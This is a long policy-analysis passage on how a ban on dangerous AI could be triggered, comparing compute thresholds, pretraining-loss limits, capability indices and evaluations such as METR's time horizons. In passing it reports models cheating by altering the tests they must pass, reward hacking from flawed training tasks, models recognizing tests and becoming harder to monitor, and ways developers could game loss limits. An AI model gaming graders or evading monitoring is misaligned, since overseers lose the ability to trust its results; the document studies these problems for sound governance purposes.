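Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls to a sixth of its previous level each year. The table applies this rate, along with a slower and a faster one, to an ability that takes 10^26 operations today.

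| Years later | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Sixteenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Two | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Three | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

In the middle column, a project that would need 16,000 chips for six months comes to need only 500 chips for one month. A regulator would have a fair chance of noticing the larger run but very little chance of noticing the smaller one.

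The calculation assumes a constant rate, and people who study that rate disagree widely about what it is. A commenter on *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post about how cheaply later developers can match an earlier model, read the post's data as showing a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in cost. The commenter considered that an overestimate but thought threefold was too low, partly because estimates based on pretraining alone leave out gains from post-training and from copying stronger models. A threshold set at a tenth of a dangerous level would last about 25 months at the threefold rate, 15 months at the sixfold rate and 10 months at the sixteenfold rate.

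The table also assumes that a given improvement helps small training runs as much as large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many help large runs more. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but 4 times at 10^25. Part of a leading laboratory's measured progress would then be unavailable to somebody with 500 chips, and the bottom row of the table would overstate how easy covert development is. Secrecy has the same effect, since a small developer can't use methods it doesn't know about. I expect neither effect to stop the drift, though either could slow it for everyone outside the leading companies.

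Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to single out the leading developers has to rise, because hardware gets cheaper and more companies pass any fixed figure. A threshold meant to enforce a ban has to fall, because the ban concerns a fixed level of ability, which takes less compute to reach as methods improve. A legislature that wants to do both will need two separate thresholds.

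### The disclosure about Claude

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Anthropic later clarified that its totals include reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

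Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be "much bigger" (Willison, 2025). Twenty-one months later, most new models were still below 10^26 FLOP.

A law that starts at 10^26 FLOPs therefore leaves out some of the most capable models in the world, unless it has another way to reach them. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion. He also blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside regulation, but the evidence for that is weaker. California said the attack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). But the law also limits reportable incidents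 by the kind of harm involved, so compute may not have been the deciding factor.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. He had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 for the mid-sized Opus 4 models and now thinks some of them fall below 10^26. Nesov follows these numbers closely, so his revision fairly indicates how wrong a regulator relying on outside estimates could be. A regulator using his earlier guess would have believed that the law covered models that were exempt.

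Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that this would impose costs on smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. He put leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's figures, published four days later, weaken that comparison for most of its own models. McCandlish argued that the change might affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Sacks could still be right about small firms if the duties are expensive, but his objection is much weaker if crossing 10^25 only means filing a notice and taking a first round of tests.

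### Ability that the count leaves out

Gains from reinforcement learning can be hard to detect from total training compute. The first reasoning models improved greatly while their total training compute barely rose, because developers had started from a very small base of reinforcement learning. This happened even though reinforcement learning uses a great deal of compute for what the model learns. Ord estimates that a model can take in about three bits of information per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning on long problems, it may write 10,000 tokens before finding out whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit. Ord also suspects that reinforcement learning deepens the skills a developer chooses to train without improving others. A few deep skills, such as hacking or AI research, may be enough to give a model a precursor trait.

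Caputo doubted that the AI Act's phrase about cumulative training compute would cover reasoning models without being stretched "quite far". The act's preamble supports a broader reading than he suggests, since it counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning. Drafters have largely closed this gap, but Anthropic's totals were below 10^26 even with reinforcement learning included.

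Computing during use is harder to deal with because it happens after training, so a regulator's record of training compute doesn't include it. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart of scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. The model's score rose from roughly 20% to 80% when it used about a hundred times more computing per answer, with no change to its weights. A company with a billion users could hardly afford that much computing for every question, but a research team trying to design one better training method could afford it, and so could a criminal with one valuable target.

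Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer benefit from training that somebody else paid for. In its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model. Large-scale reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME to 47%, while training on examples written by R1 raised it to about 73%. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for its distilled models. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, one training pass through them took less than 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the American threshold.

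A law could close the loophole by adding the teacher's compute to the student's total, but it would also cover thousands of harmless models, including small ones for phones, whose makers used a large model to write a few training examples. A better rule might count the teacher's compute only when the teacher's outputs make up a substantial part of the training data, though lawmakers would have to define "substantial" with a number.

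Developers can also divide the training between companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and sells the weights to a sister company, which adds another 8 × 10^25. If each counts only its own work, both stay under 10^26, although the finished model took 1.6 × 10^26. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines this kind of reuse along with fine-tuning, extra computing during use, and "model expansion", in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting from scratch. The remedy for divided training is to count the operations performed by every owner of the weights. This requires records, which are often missing for models downloaded from the internet.

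Systems split into parts are harder to cover. A developer could train four specialist models with 5 × 10^25 operations each and add a small program that sends every question to the right one. No single model would cross the American threshold, but customers would use a single product built with 2 × 10^26 operations. Caputo notes that the AI Act regulates "models" and that systems and agents may be replacing them as the main sources of risk. A drafter could add up the training compute of every model a product depends on, but the rule would then also cover ordinary software that calls several models.

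### A filter for deciding whom to test

Heim and Koessler (2024) made the best-known defence of the approach in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and argue that regulators should use it only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would trigger notification and closer study, and the results would determine which precautions the developer must take. They also argue that regulators should update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

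Sara Hooker, then head of research at the nonprofit lab of the AI company Cohere, was much more sceptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds governments had written were likely to fail. She pointed to smaller models that outperformed much larger ones. Her proposals included thresholds that adjust as the field changes and an index that combines compute with other indicators of risk. The two sides were closer on revising thresholds than the titles of their papers suggest.

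Both works appeared in mid-2024, before o1 and only months into the speed-up that Epoch AI found in its index. A METR benchmark, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, shows a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Much of what followed supports Hooker. Reasoning models weakened the link between pretraining and ability, and Anthropic reached the frontier with less training compute than the threshold American lawmakers had chosen.

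Her critique is weaker against a filter that is set low and revised often. A false alarm means some extra paperwork and testing for a developer, whereas a dangerous model that the filter misses may get no outside scrutiny before release, which favours a low threshold. Compute also still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. By Nesov's rough figures, if Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26.

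The AI Act partly guards against its compute threshold becoming outdated. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations if its abilities warrant it, and the act requires the Commission to keep the thresholds up to date. Caputo expects the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies, because it gives officials with limited staff a definite cutoff. If so, the power to designate models below the threshold will help only if someone is looking for them.

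Another option is to count a company's research computing as well as the final run for each model. Developers use many smaller experiments to find methods that reduce the compute needed for the final run, so a per-model total misses much of the computing that produces the drift. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for rules that restrict this research compute. His model makes software progress proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With labour unchanged, a tenfold cut in research compute would slow progress to about 35% of its previous pace. The exponents are assumptions, but whatever their true values, company-wide computing is harder to divide into innocent-looking pieces than a single training run.

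A ban's compute threshold also has to leave a safety margin. Suppose officials believe that training a prohibited system would take 10^27 operations today, and they want a threshold that, three years from now, will still trigger before the line without another vote. They would have to set it at 4.6 × 10^24 operations if the compute required falls sixfold a year, or at 3.7 × 10^25 if it falls threefold. Llama 3.1, which anyone has been able to download since 2024, exceeds both thresholds.

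## Pretraining loss and general capability scores as limits

Training compute measures what a developer puts into a model. Pretraining loss measures what comes out of the first training stage, which is a network that predicts text more or less well. To calculate it, a tester runs the network on text it has not seen and notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Suppose a text begins "She put the kettle" and continues with three more tokens:

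| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| on | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| for | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| tea | 0.50 | 0.69 |

(0.22 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3 ≈ 0.77

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is about 2.2, so each prediction was roughly as uncertain as a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Lower is better, so a model crosses a limit on loss by falling below it. Companies often report the loss as "log-perplexity".

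Unlike a count of operations, pretraining loss reflects improvements in algorithms. If two developers each use 10^25 operations and one has a better network design, their compute totals are identical but the better design produces a lower loss. A limit on loss therefore doesn't weaken as methods become more efficient. Loss also helps with enforcement because engineers track it during training and could stop a run as it approached the limit. Most tests of ability can't be run until the model can follow instructions.

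### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using loss in this way. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor, so progress in prediction is what to track. He wanted a measure that companies could compare and use in shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures as a start, although they would show competitors where the company stood.

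Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then set the next limit and the next milestone. Unlike a ban on superintelligence, which fixes a level of ability, these limits would rise as oversight improved. He did not give a number for the first limit or say who would decide when the milestone had been met. Several OpenAI employees soon said that the company was not making a specific proposal.

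The published figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen portion of OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

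Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. At the recent pace, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the earlier pace, the same progress would take roughly three to four years. The range comes from extrapolating recent progress on one company's code, and the fact that it lies around a perplexity of two has no special significance.

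The trend is somewhat uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being nearly three years apart. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort that part of the graph. OpenAI also concedes that the test set is small. Toby Ord suspected that the later acceleration was partly an artifact, because the test uses code and recent models train on more of it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text correlate strongly in open-weight models. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models.

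*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses of limiting pretraining loss that Pachocki admitted. Companies' losses are hard to compare. Loss is also detached from evaluations that people can act on, since a regulator can't tell from a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 whether a model can now hack into a bank. It leaves out every advance made after pretraining. Finally, nobody knows how low loss can go, or therefore how much room for improvement remains. It can't reach zero on real text because some tokens, such as those in a randomly chosen password, are unpredictable even in principle.

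### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and welcoming shared measures. His main objection concerned progress after pretraining. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the pairs:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
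|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, largely because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. If developers had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, they would have had to withhold GPT-4.5 while o3 remained lawful. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as writing that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper ...". Loss can therefore help show that a model is at least fairly capable, but enforcing a ban requires evidence about the most a model can do.

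Kaplan also thought the measure was too easy to manipulate. A company could change its training recipe or the format of the test to make the reported loss worse without making the model less capable.

Kaplan's remaining objection was that a limit might make development more dangerous. If the limit covers only pretraining, companies have a reason to build smaller pretrained models and train them with more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed tasks can reward cheating. Anthropic has thousands of training tasks and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). The incentive is plausible, but the size of the extra risk is harder to judge. According to oaoage, Kaplan calls his evidence preliminary and circumstantial.

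He would keep loss as one measure alongside a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within each company would check the figures, since nobody else can examine unreleased models. Kaplan says the measures could support Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. The added measures would also cover much of what loss misses, although the evasion test has to work on models that may recognize when they are being tested.

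Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a cap on loss would not prevent. He fitted a line to 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting a model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress happened without improvement in loss. By these figures, a cap would at best halve the speed of progress.

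Even that may be optimistic. During the period Ivanov studied, developers were free to improve pretraining, so they split their staff and chips between it and post-training. Under a cap, they would move much of their pretraining effort to post-training, which would probably then advance faster than 6.9 points a year. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, such a system could then design smarter ones without any company crossing the limit.

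### Comparing companies that cut text differently

Pretraining loss is hard to compare across companies partly because they use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) noted that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Predicting a short piece of a word is easier than predicting the whole word, so Anthropic's loss per token comes out lower. A common limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the line than equally good ones from OpenAI.

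A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Two models read the same 1,000-byte passage (a byte stores about one English letter). Both predict it equally well, and for each model the negative logarithms of its predicted probabilities add up to 200.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

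With a limit of 0.70 per token, model B would be over the line and model A would have plenty of room, although neither is the better predictor. Dividing by bytes instead removes the difference, because the passage has the same number of bytes however a company cuts it up. The conversion is simple:

loss per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / number of bytes

This adjustment is practical, since Ivanov compared open models from several companies using a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. OpenAI employees also told Davidmanheim that the adjustment would not be hard. He mainly objected that a company proposing a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

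Loss per byte still depends on the text. OpenAI measures loss on its own code and Anthropic on other data, so Kaplan warned against comparing the heights of the two curves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared test set. Keeping it useful would take more work. If companies can read the text, they can train on it, deliberately or by accident, and their models will then predict it better without being more capable. The third party would have to keep the text secret and replace it regularly. Each new set would have a different floor, so a limit of 0.20 per byte on this year's text might correspond to 0.22 on next year's.

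The testers would also have to set how much earlier text a model is given, because a model predicts the last line of a program better when it has the rest of the file. They would need access to the unreleased pretrained network as well. Testing the finished chatbot wouldn't be enough, since post-training changes the probabilities a model gives to ordinary text.

### Gaming the measure and storing up progress

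Developers could game a limit on loss. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on any text containing one but may still be brilliant. A milder version would be less conspicuous. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70 and semicolons make up one in every hundred tokens of the test code. If the developer trains the model to give each semicolon a probability of one in a billion, each one adds about 20.7 to the total loss, and the average rises to about 0.90. The model now looks about as good as GPT-4 did in 2023. A little more training could restore the semicolons after the test.

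An auditor who examined the loss for each kind of token would catch this quickly. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model some extra training to bring out abilities the company has hidden. They worry more about changes that might be innocent. A company could switch to a different training goal, such as predicting several tokens at once or filling in missing words, or adopt an odd tokenizer for sound engineering reasons. Its reported loss might then rise, and the auditor would have to decide whether the company was evading the limit.

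Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a company could easily raise its model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the company cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that a company willing to sabotage its own score could do this, but thought most other plausible measures were easier to manipulate.

Loss can also be misleading when nobody is cheating, because it penalises confident mistakes very heavily. Imagine a test of ten tokens. One model always gives the right token a probability of 0.45 but ranks a wrong token slightly higher, so its first choice is never correct. Its loss is 0.80. Another model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 nine times and 0.0001 once. Its first choice is correct nine times out of ten, yet its loss is worse, at 0.93. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses the problem mathematically in more general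 terms and finds that a more confident model scores better on perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. Real models of different sizes seldom differ this starkly, but near a legal limit developers would be arguing over differences of a hundredth.

Even a limit that nobody games creates an overhang, a stock of unused methods that allows a sudden jump if the limit ends or someone breaks it. While the limit holds, companies can't train a better predictor, but their researchers can keep learning how to. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer that waited a year could get as much from its chips as the old methods would get from six times the computing. After two years, the factor would be 36. Under Pachocki's plan, the wait depends on a research milestone, so a harder monitoring problem would mean a longer wait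 and a larger jump when the limit rises.

The methods can also leak. Stein-Perlman expects China to steal them, which would probably end the agreement. He would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research. An overhang also matters under a permanent ban. Lawful developers would never use what they had learned, but a secret project that stole it would need fewer chips and be harder to find.

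Larsen and colleagues nevertheless favour the limit, even in a simple form in which companies agree not to train better predictors for at least the next few months. They argue that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. If companies move chips from improving models to other work, they can move them back, and if they delay using a finished model, they can use its abilities as soon as the delay ends. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the extra time does more good than the later burst of progress does harm. Developers might also raise the limit gradually or keep it permanently. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice flagrant gaming and improve the standard. They think the missing coverage of post-training makes the proposal incomplete rather than harmful, unless it crowds out something better.

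They support the proposal on the condition that a reasonable third party judges compliance, and they would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods too. Without that limit, the case for the proposal depends on how companies and governments use the extra months. If they use that time to work on monitoring, as Pachocki intends, oversight will at least be better when the later jump comes.

### A single score for general ability

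Unlike pretraining loss, Kaplan's capability score is measured on finished models, so it includes the effects of reinforcement learning. A limit set on one well-known test would quickly stop working. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, was difficult for GPT-3, which scored 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% three years later, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Once every leading model is near the maximum, the test no longer shows which of them is closest to a prohibited level.

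The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many tests of different difficulty. Its statistical method, item response theory, comes from human examinations, where it lets examiners compare students who answered different questions. The model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between its ability C and the test's difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a describes how sharply scores rise with ability. If a is 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should get 88% on a test of difficulty 130 and 27% on one of difficulty 160. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit thousands of actual results. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short technical note, lists the advantages of this method. A tester can estimate a model's score from any subset of the tests, and can add harder tests to the same scale as the old ones become too easy.

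A regulator could use such an index to set a safety margin measured in time. Epoch's public index has risen by about 16.6 points a year at the frontier, so at that pace a trigger 8 points below a prohibited level would give about six months' warning. In the earlier comparison, an index limit of 145 would have stopped o3 and allowed GPT-4.5, while a limit on pretraining loss would have done the reverse.

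However, the scale has no natural units. Epoch set it by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. When its staff add tests and recalculate, older models' scores can shift slightly, so a law would have to specify which version counts. Companies can also build their own versions. Anthropic's draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. *Epoch AI*, a companion note, warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, so a limit of 160 would mean something different at Anthropic than elsewhere.

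An average over many tests also hides uneven ability. A model that is exceptional at hacking but unremarkable at most other things might have a modest score. An index therefore works better alongside tests for specific dangerous abilities than in place of them.

### Testing whether a system matches humans

The US bills define superintelligence by comparison with people, and researchers have tried to make that comparison using loss. In 2023, Barnett and Besiroglu proposed the Direct Approach, which Liu (2024) explains in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*. A judge reads a text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. On average, each token adds evidence equal to the model's loss minus the floor. If that difference is 0.01 per token, an ideal judge needs about 460 tokens on average to reach odds of 100 to 1, and if it is 0.001, about 4,600. The argument is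 that a model that can imitate a scientist for the length of a research paper can do whatever the scientist did to write it.

This gives "matches humans" a definite meaning, but a court could hardly use it, because the calculation needs the floor, which nobody knows. The test is also a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. A dangerous system could fail it, because a model can do excellent science in prose that no one would mistake for a person's. Liu estimated that producing human-like scientific papers by scaling up GPT would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Less than three years later, AI systems were making major discoveries in mathematics at far lower cost, partly because reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems without first teaching it to imitate human writing perfectly.

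A limit based on comparing models' loss directly with people's would be worse, because by that standard AI overtook humans years before anyone proposed a ban. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next token in ordinary web text and found that people did worse than even small language models.

An index such as Epoch's could in principle include people, since they can take the same tests, but legislators would still have to decide which people to include. A physicist may do very well on the physics questions and fail those on law, so a panel of specialists would score far above any one of its members.

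Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made that choice explicitly in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their score draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence. The score covers ten areas, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 about 57%. GPT-5 got full or nearly full marks in mathematics, reading and writing, and general knowledge, but zero for storing long-term memories.

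This comes closest to a usable legal test. It specifies the human standard, and a prosecutor could count its ten areas when a statute refers to "most domains". A legislature would have to choose whether to base the limit on the total score or on the scores in separate areas, because a system with full marks in every area except memory would score 90% and still be unable to remember the previous day's work. That system might nevertheless be able to automate AI research, and the sponsors of the US ban would want to stop it long before its memory improved.

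The score also cannot distinguish human-level from superhuman ability, because each area is capped at 10%. A model that does mathematics like a good student gets the same mark as one that proves famous conjectures. The score could support a claim that a system matches an educated adult, which is what the summary of the Sanders and Casar bill required. The introduced text instead sets the threshold at exceeding human performance, and showing that would take harder tests and a comparison with experts.

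Prosecutors would also have to defend any of these scores in court. A defendant facing prison would ask to see the questions and to have an independent expert repeat the test. If the court agreed, the questions could become public, and developers could train their next models on the answers.

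## Capability evaluations as proof that a line is near or crossed

To enforce a ban on particular abilities, a regulator needs more specific evidence than an index score. It has to know, for example, whether a model can break into a defended network or guide an amateur through making a virus. The leading developers already use capability evaluations to test for such abilities and choose their safeguards, and a regulator would probably start from the same methods.

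### From a harm to a finding

Testers get from a feared harm to a finding in six steps. The table follows one example, with an invented threshold.

| Step | In the example | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | An amateur makes and releases a known virus | Which harms are bad enough to count |
| Describe the ability | Guiding a novice through the laboratory work | What stops amateurs today |
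| Choose tasks | Written questions, or practical work with a harmless virus | How closely a safe task resembles the dangerous one |
| Elicit the best performance | Expert prompts, tools, safety filters switched off | When to stop trying to raise the score |
| Compare with a threshold | Novices succeed twice as often as with a search engine | Why twice, and how certain the result must be |
| Decide | Release, add safeguards or withhold | What to do if the result is unclear |

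A mistake at the second step can make all the later work irrelevant. If testers think amateurs fail because they lack knowledge, they will write an exam, and recent models do very well on exams. But if amateurs actually fail because they can't keep cells alive, a high exam score is weak evidence of danger.

METR has documented the middle steps unusually well for software work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Its staff connect the model to a program that lets it use tools, and adjust this setup on a small set of practice tasks. The model then attempts each of the main tasks six times. Reviewers check whether it cheated and whether it had enough computing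 budget. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time t that a task takes a person:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

The number b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The process takes at least one to two weeks for each model.

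The 50% success level is a choice, and the right level for a law would depend on the harm. GPT-5's time horizon at 50% was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A criminal hacker who can pick among thousands of targets needs only the kinds of tasks on which the model always succeeds. Somebody with one chance to carry out a long plan needs much higher reliability than 50%, so a 50% horizon would exaggerate that danger.

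The human times are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much better at showing how fast ability is rising than how high it is, but a regulator needs to know how high it is to judge whether a system has crossed a prohibited line.

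### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but a failure shows only that it failed with the testers' prompts, tools and budget. Another team might succeed with the same weights. Like pretraining loss, a test score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do, and a law has to allow for the model being more capable than its score shows.

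Part of that difference already exists on the day of the test, and more effort can reduce it. In early 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had AI agents attack a simulated company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved the results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated what the same agents could do for a criminal willing to pay for more tokens.

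The rest of the difference appears later, when somebody builds a better tool or trains the model further. This can be cheap if the weights are public. In *s1*, published in January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on AIME, the school mathematics contest, rose from about 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers also made it think for longer. A regulator who had tested the original model a week earlier would have had accurate results, but they would have been a poor guide to the capabilities its users would soon have.

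Gains this large are not universal. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared about 7,000 versions of open models to see how high post-training can raise a score for a given amount of pretraining compute. Pretrained models were already close to the best post-trained scores on a broad test of knowledge, but far below them on hard mathematics and following instructions. No single correction factor will therefore suit every ability, and reasoning tests need a larger one than knowledge tests. Zhang and colleagues also define the best attainable score as the level that 98% of models stay under, because a few results are always unusually high. That definition is sensible for an engineer planning a budget, but a ban also has to cover the 2% of models that score higher.

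A score can also be too high. A model may satisfy the program that grades it without doing the work, for instance by altering the test its code is supposed to pass. Among METR's tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs marked as successes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Models may also have seen public tasks during training. In March, METR (2026) found that leaving out the public tasks made little difference to most models' horizons but cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. Its high scores on those tasks seemed legitimate, so a model's result can depend heavily on the choice of tasks even without cheating. All such evidence is weaker if models recognize tests or reason without visible text, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening.

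### How wide a safety margin has to be

A safety margin has to leave the developer time to build safeguards before its models become dangerous. The numbers in the following example are illustrative. Suppose that a measured ability doubles every four months, tests run every three months, and safeguards take six months to build. In the worst case, a model scores just under the trigger on the day of a test. Three months pass before the next test, and six more before the safeguards are ready, so ability has nine months to grow:

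2^((3 + 6) / 4) = 2^2.25 ≈ 4.8

The trigger must be about 4.8 times below the danger level. If outsiders can also get 1.5 times as much out of a model as the testers did, the margin must rise to about 7 times.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot. Metavert quotes a more exact figure of 129 days from METR's data since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. The next table applies these rates to a hypothetical danger level, a time horizon of 40 hours (one working week).

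| Doubling time | Growth in nine months | Margin with an elicitation gain of 1.5 | Trigger for a 40-hour danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 158 days | 3.3 | 5.0 | 8.0 hours |
| 129 days | 4.4 | 6.5 | 6.1 hours |
| Four months | 4.8 | 7.1 | 5.6 hours |
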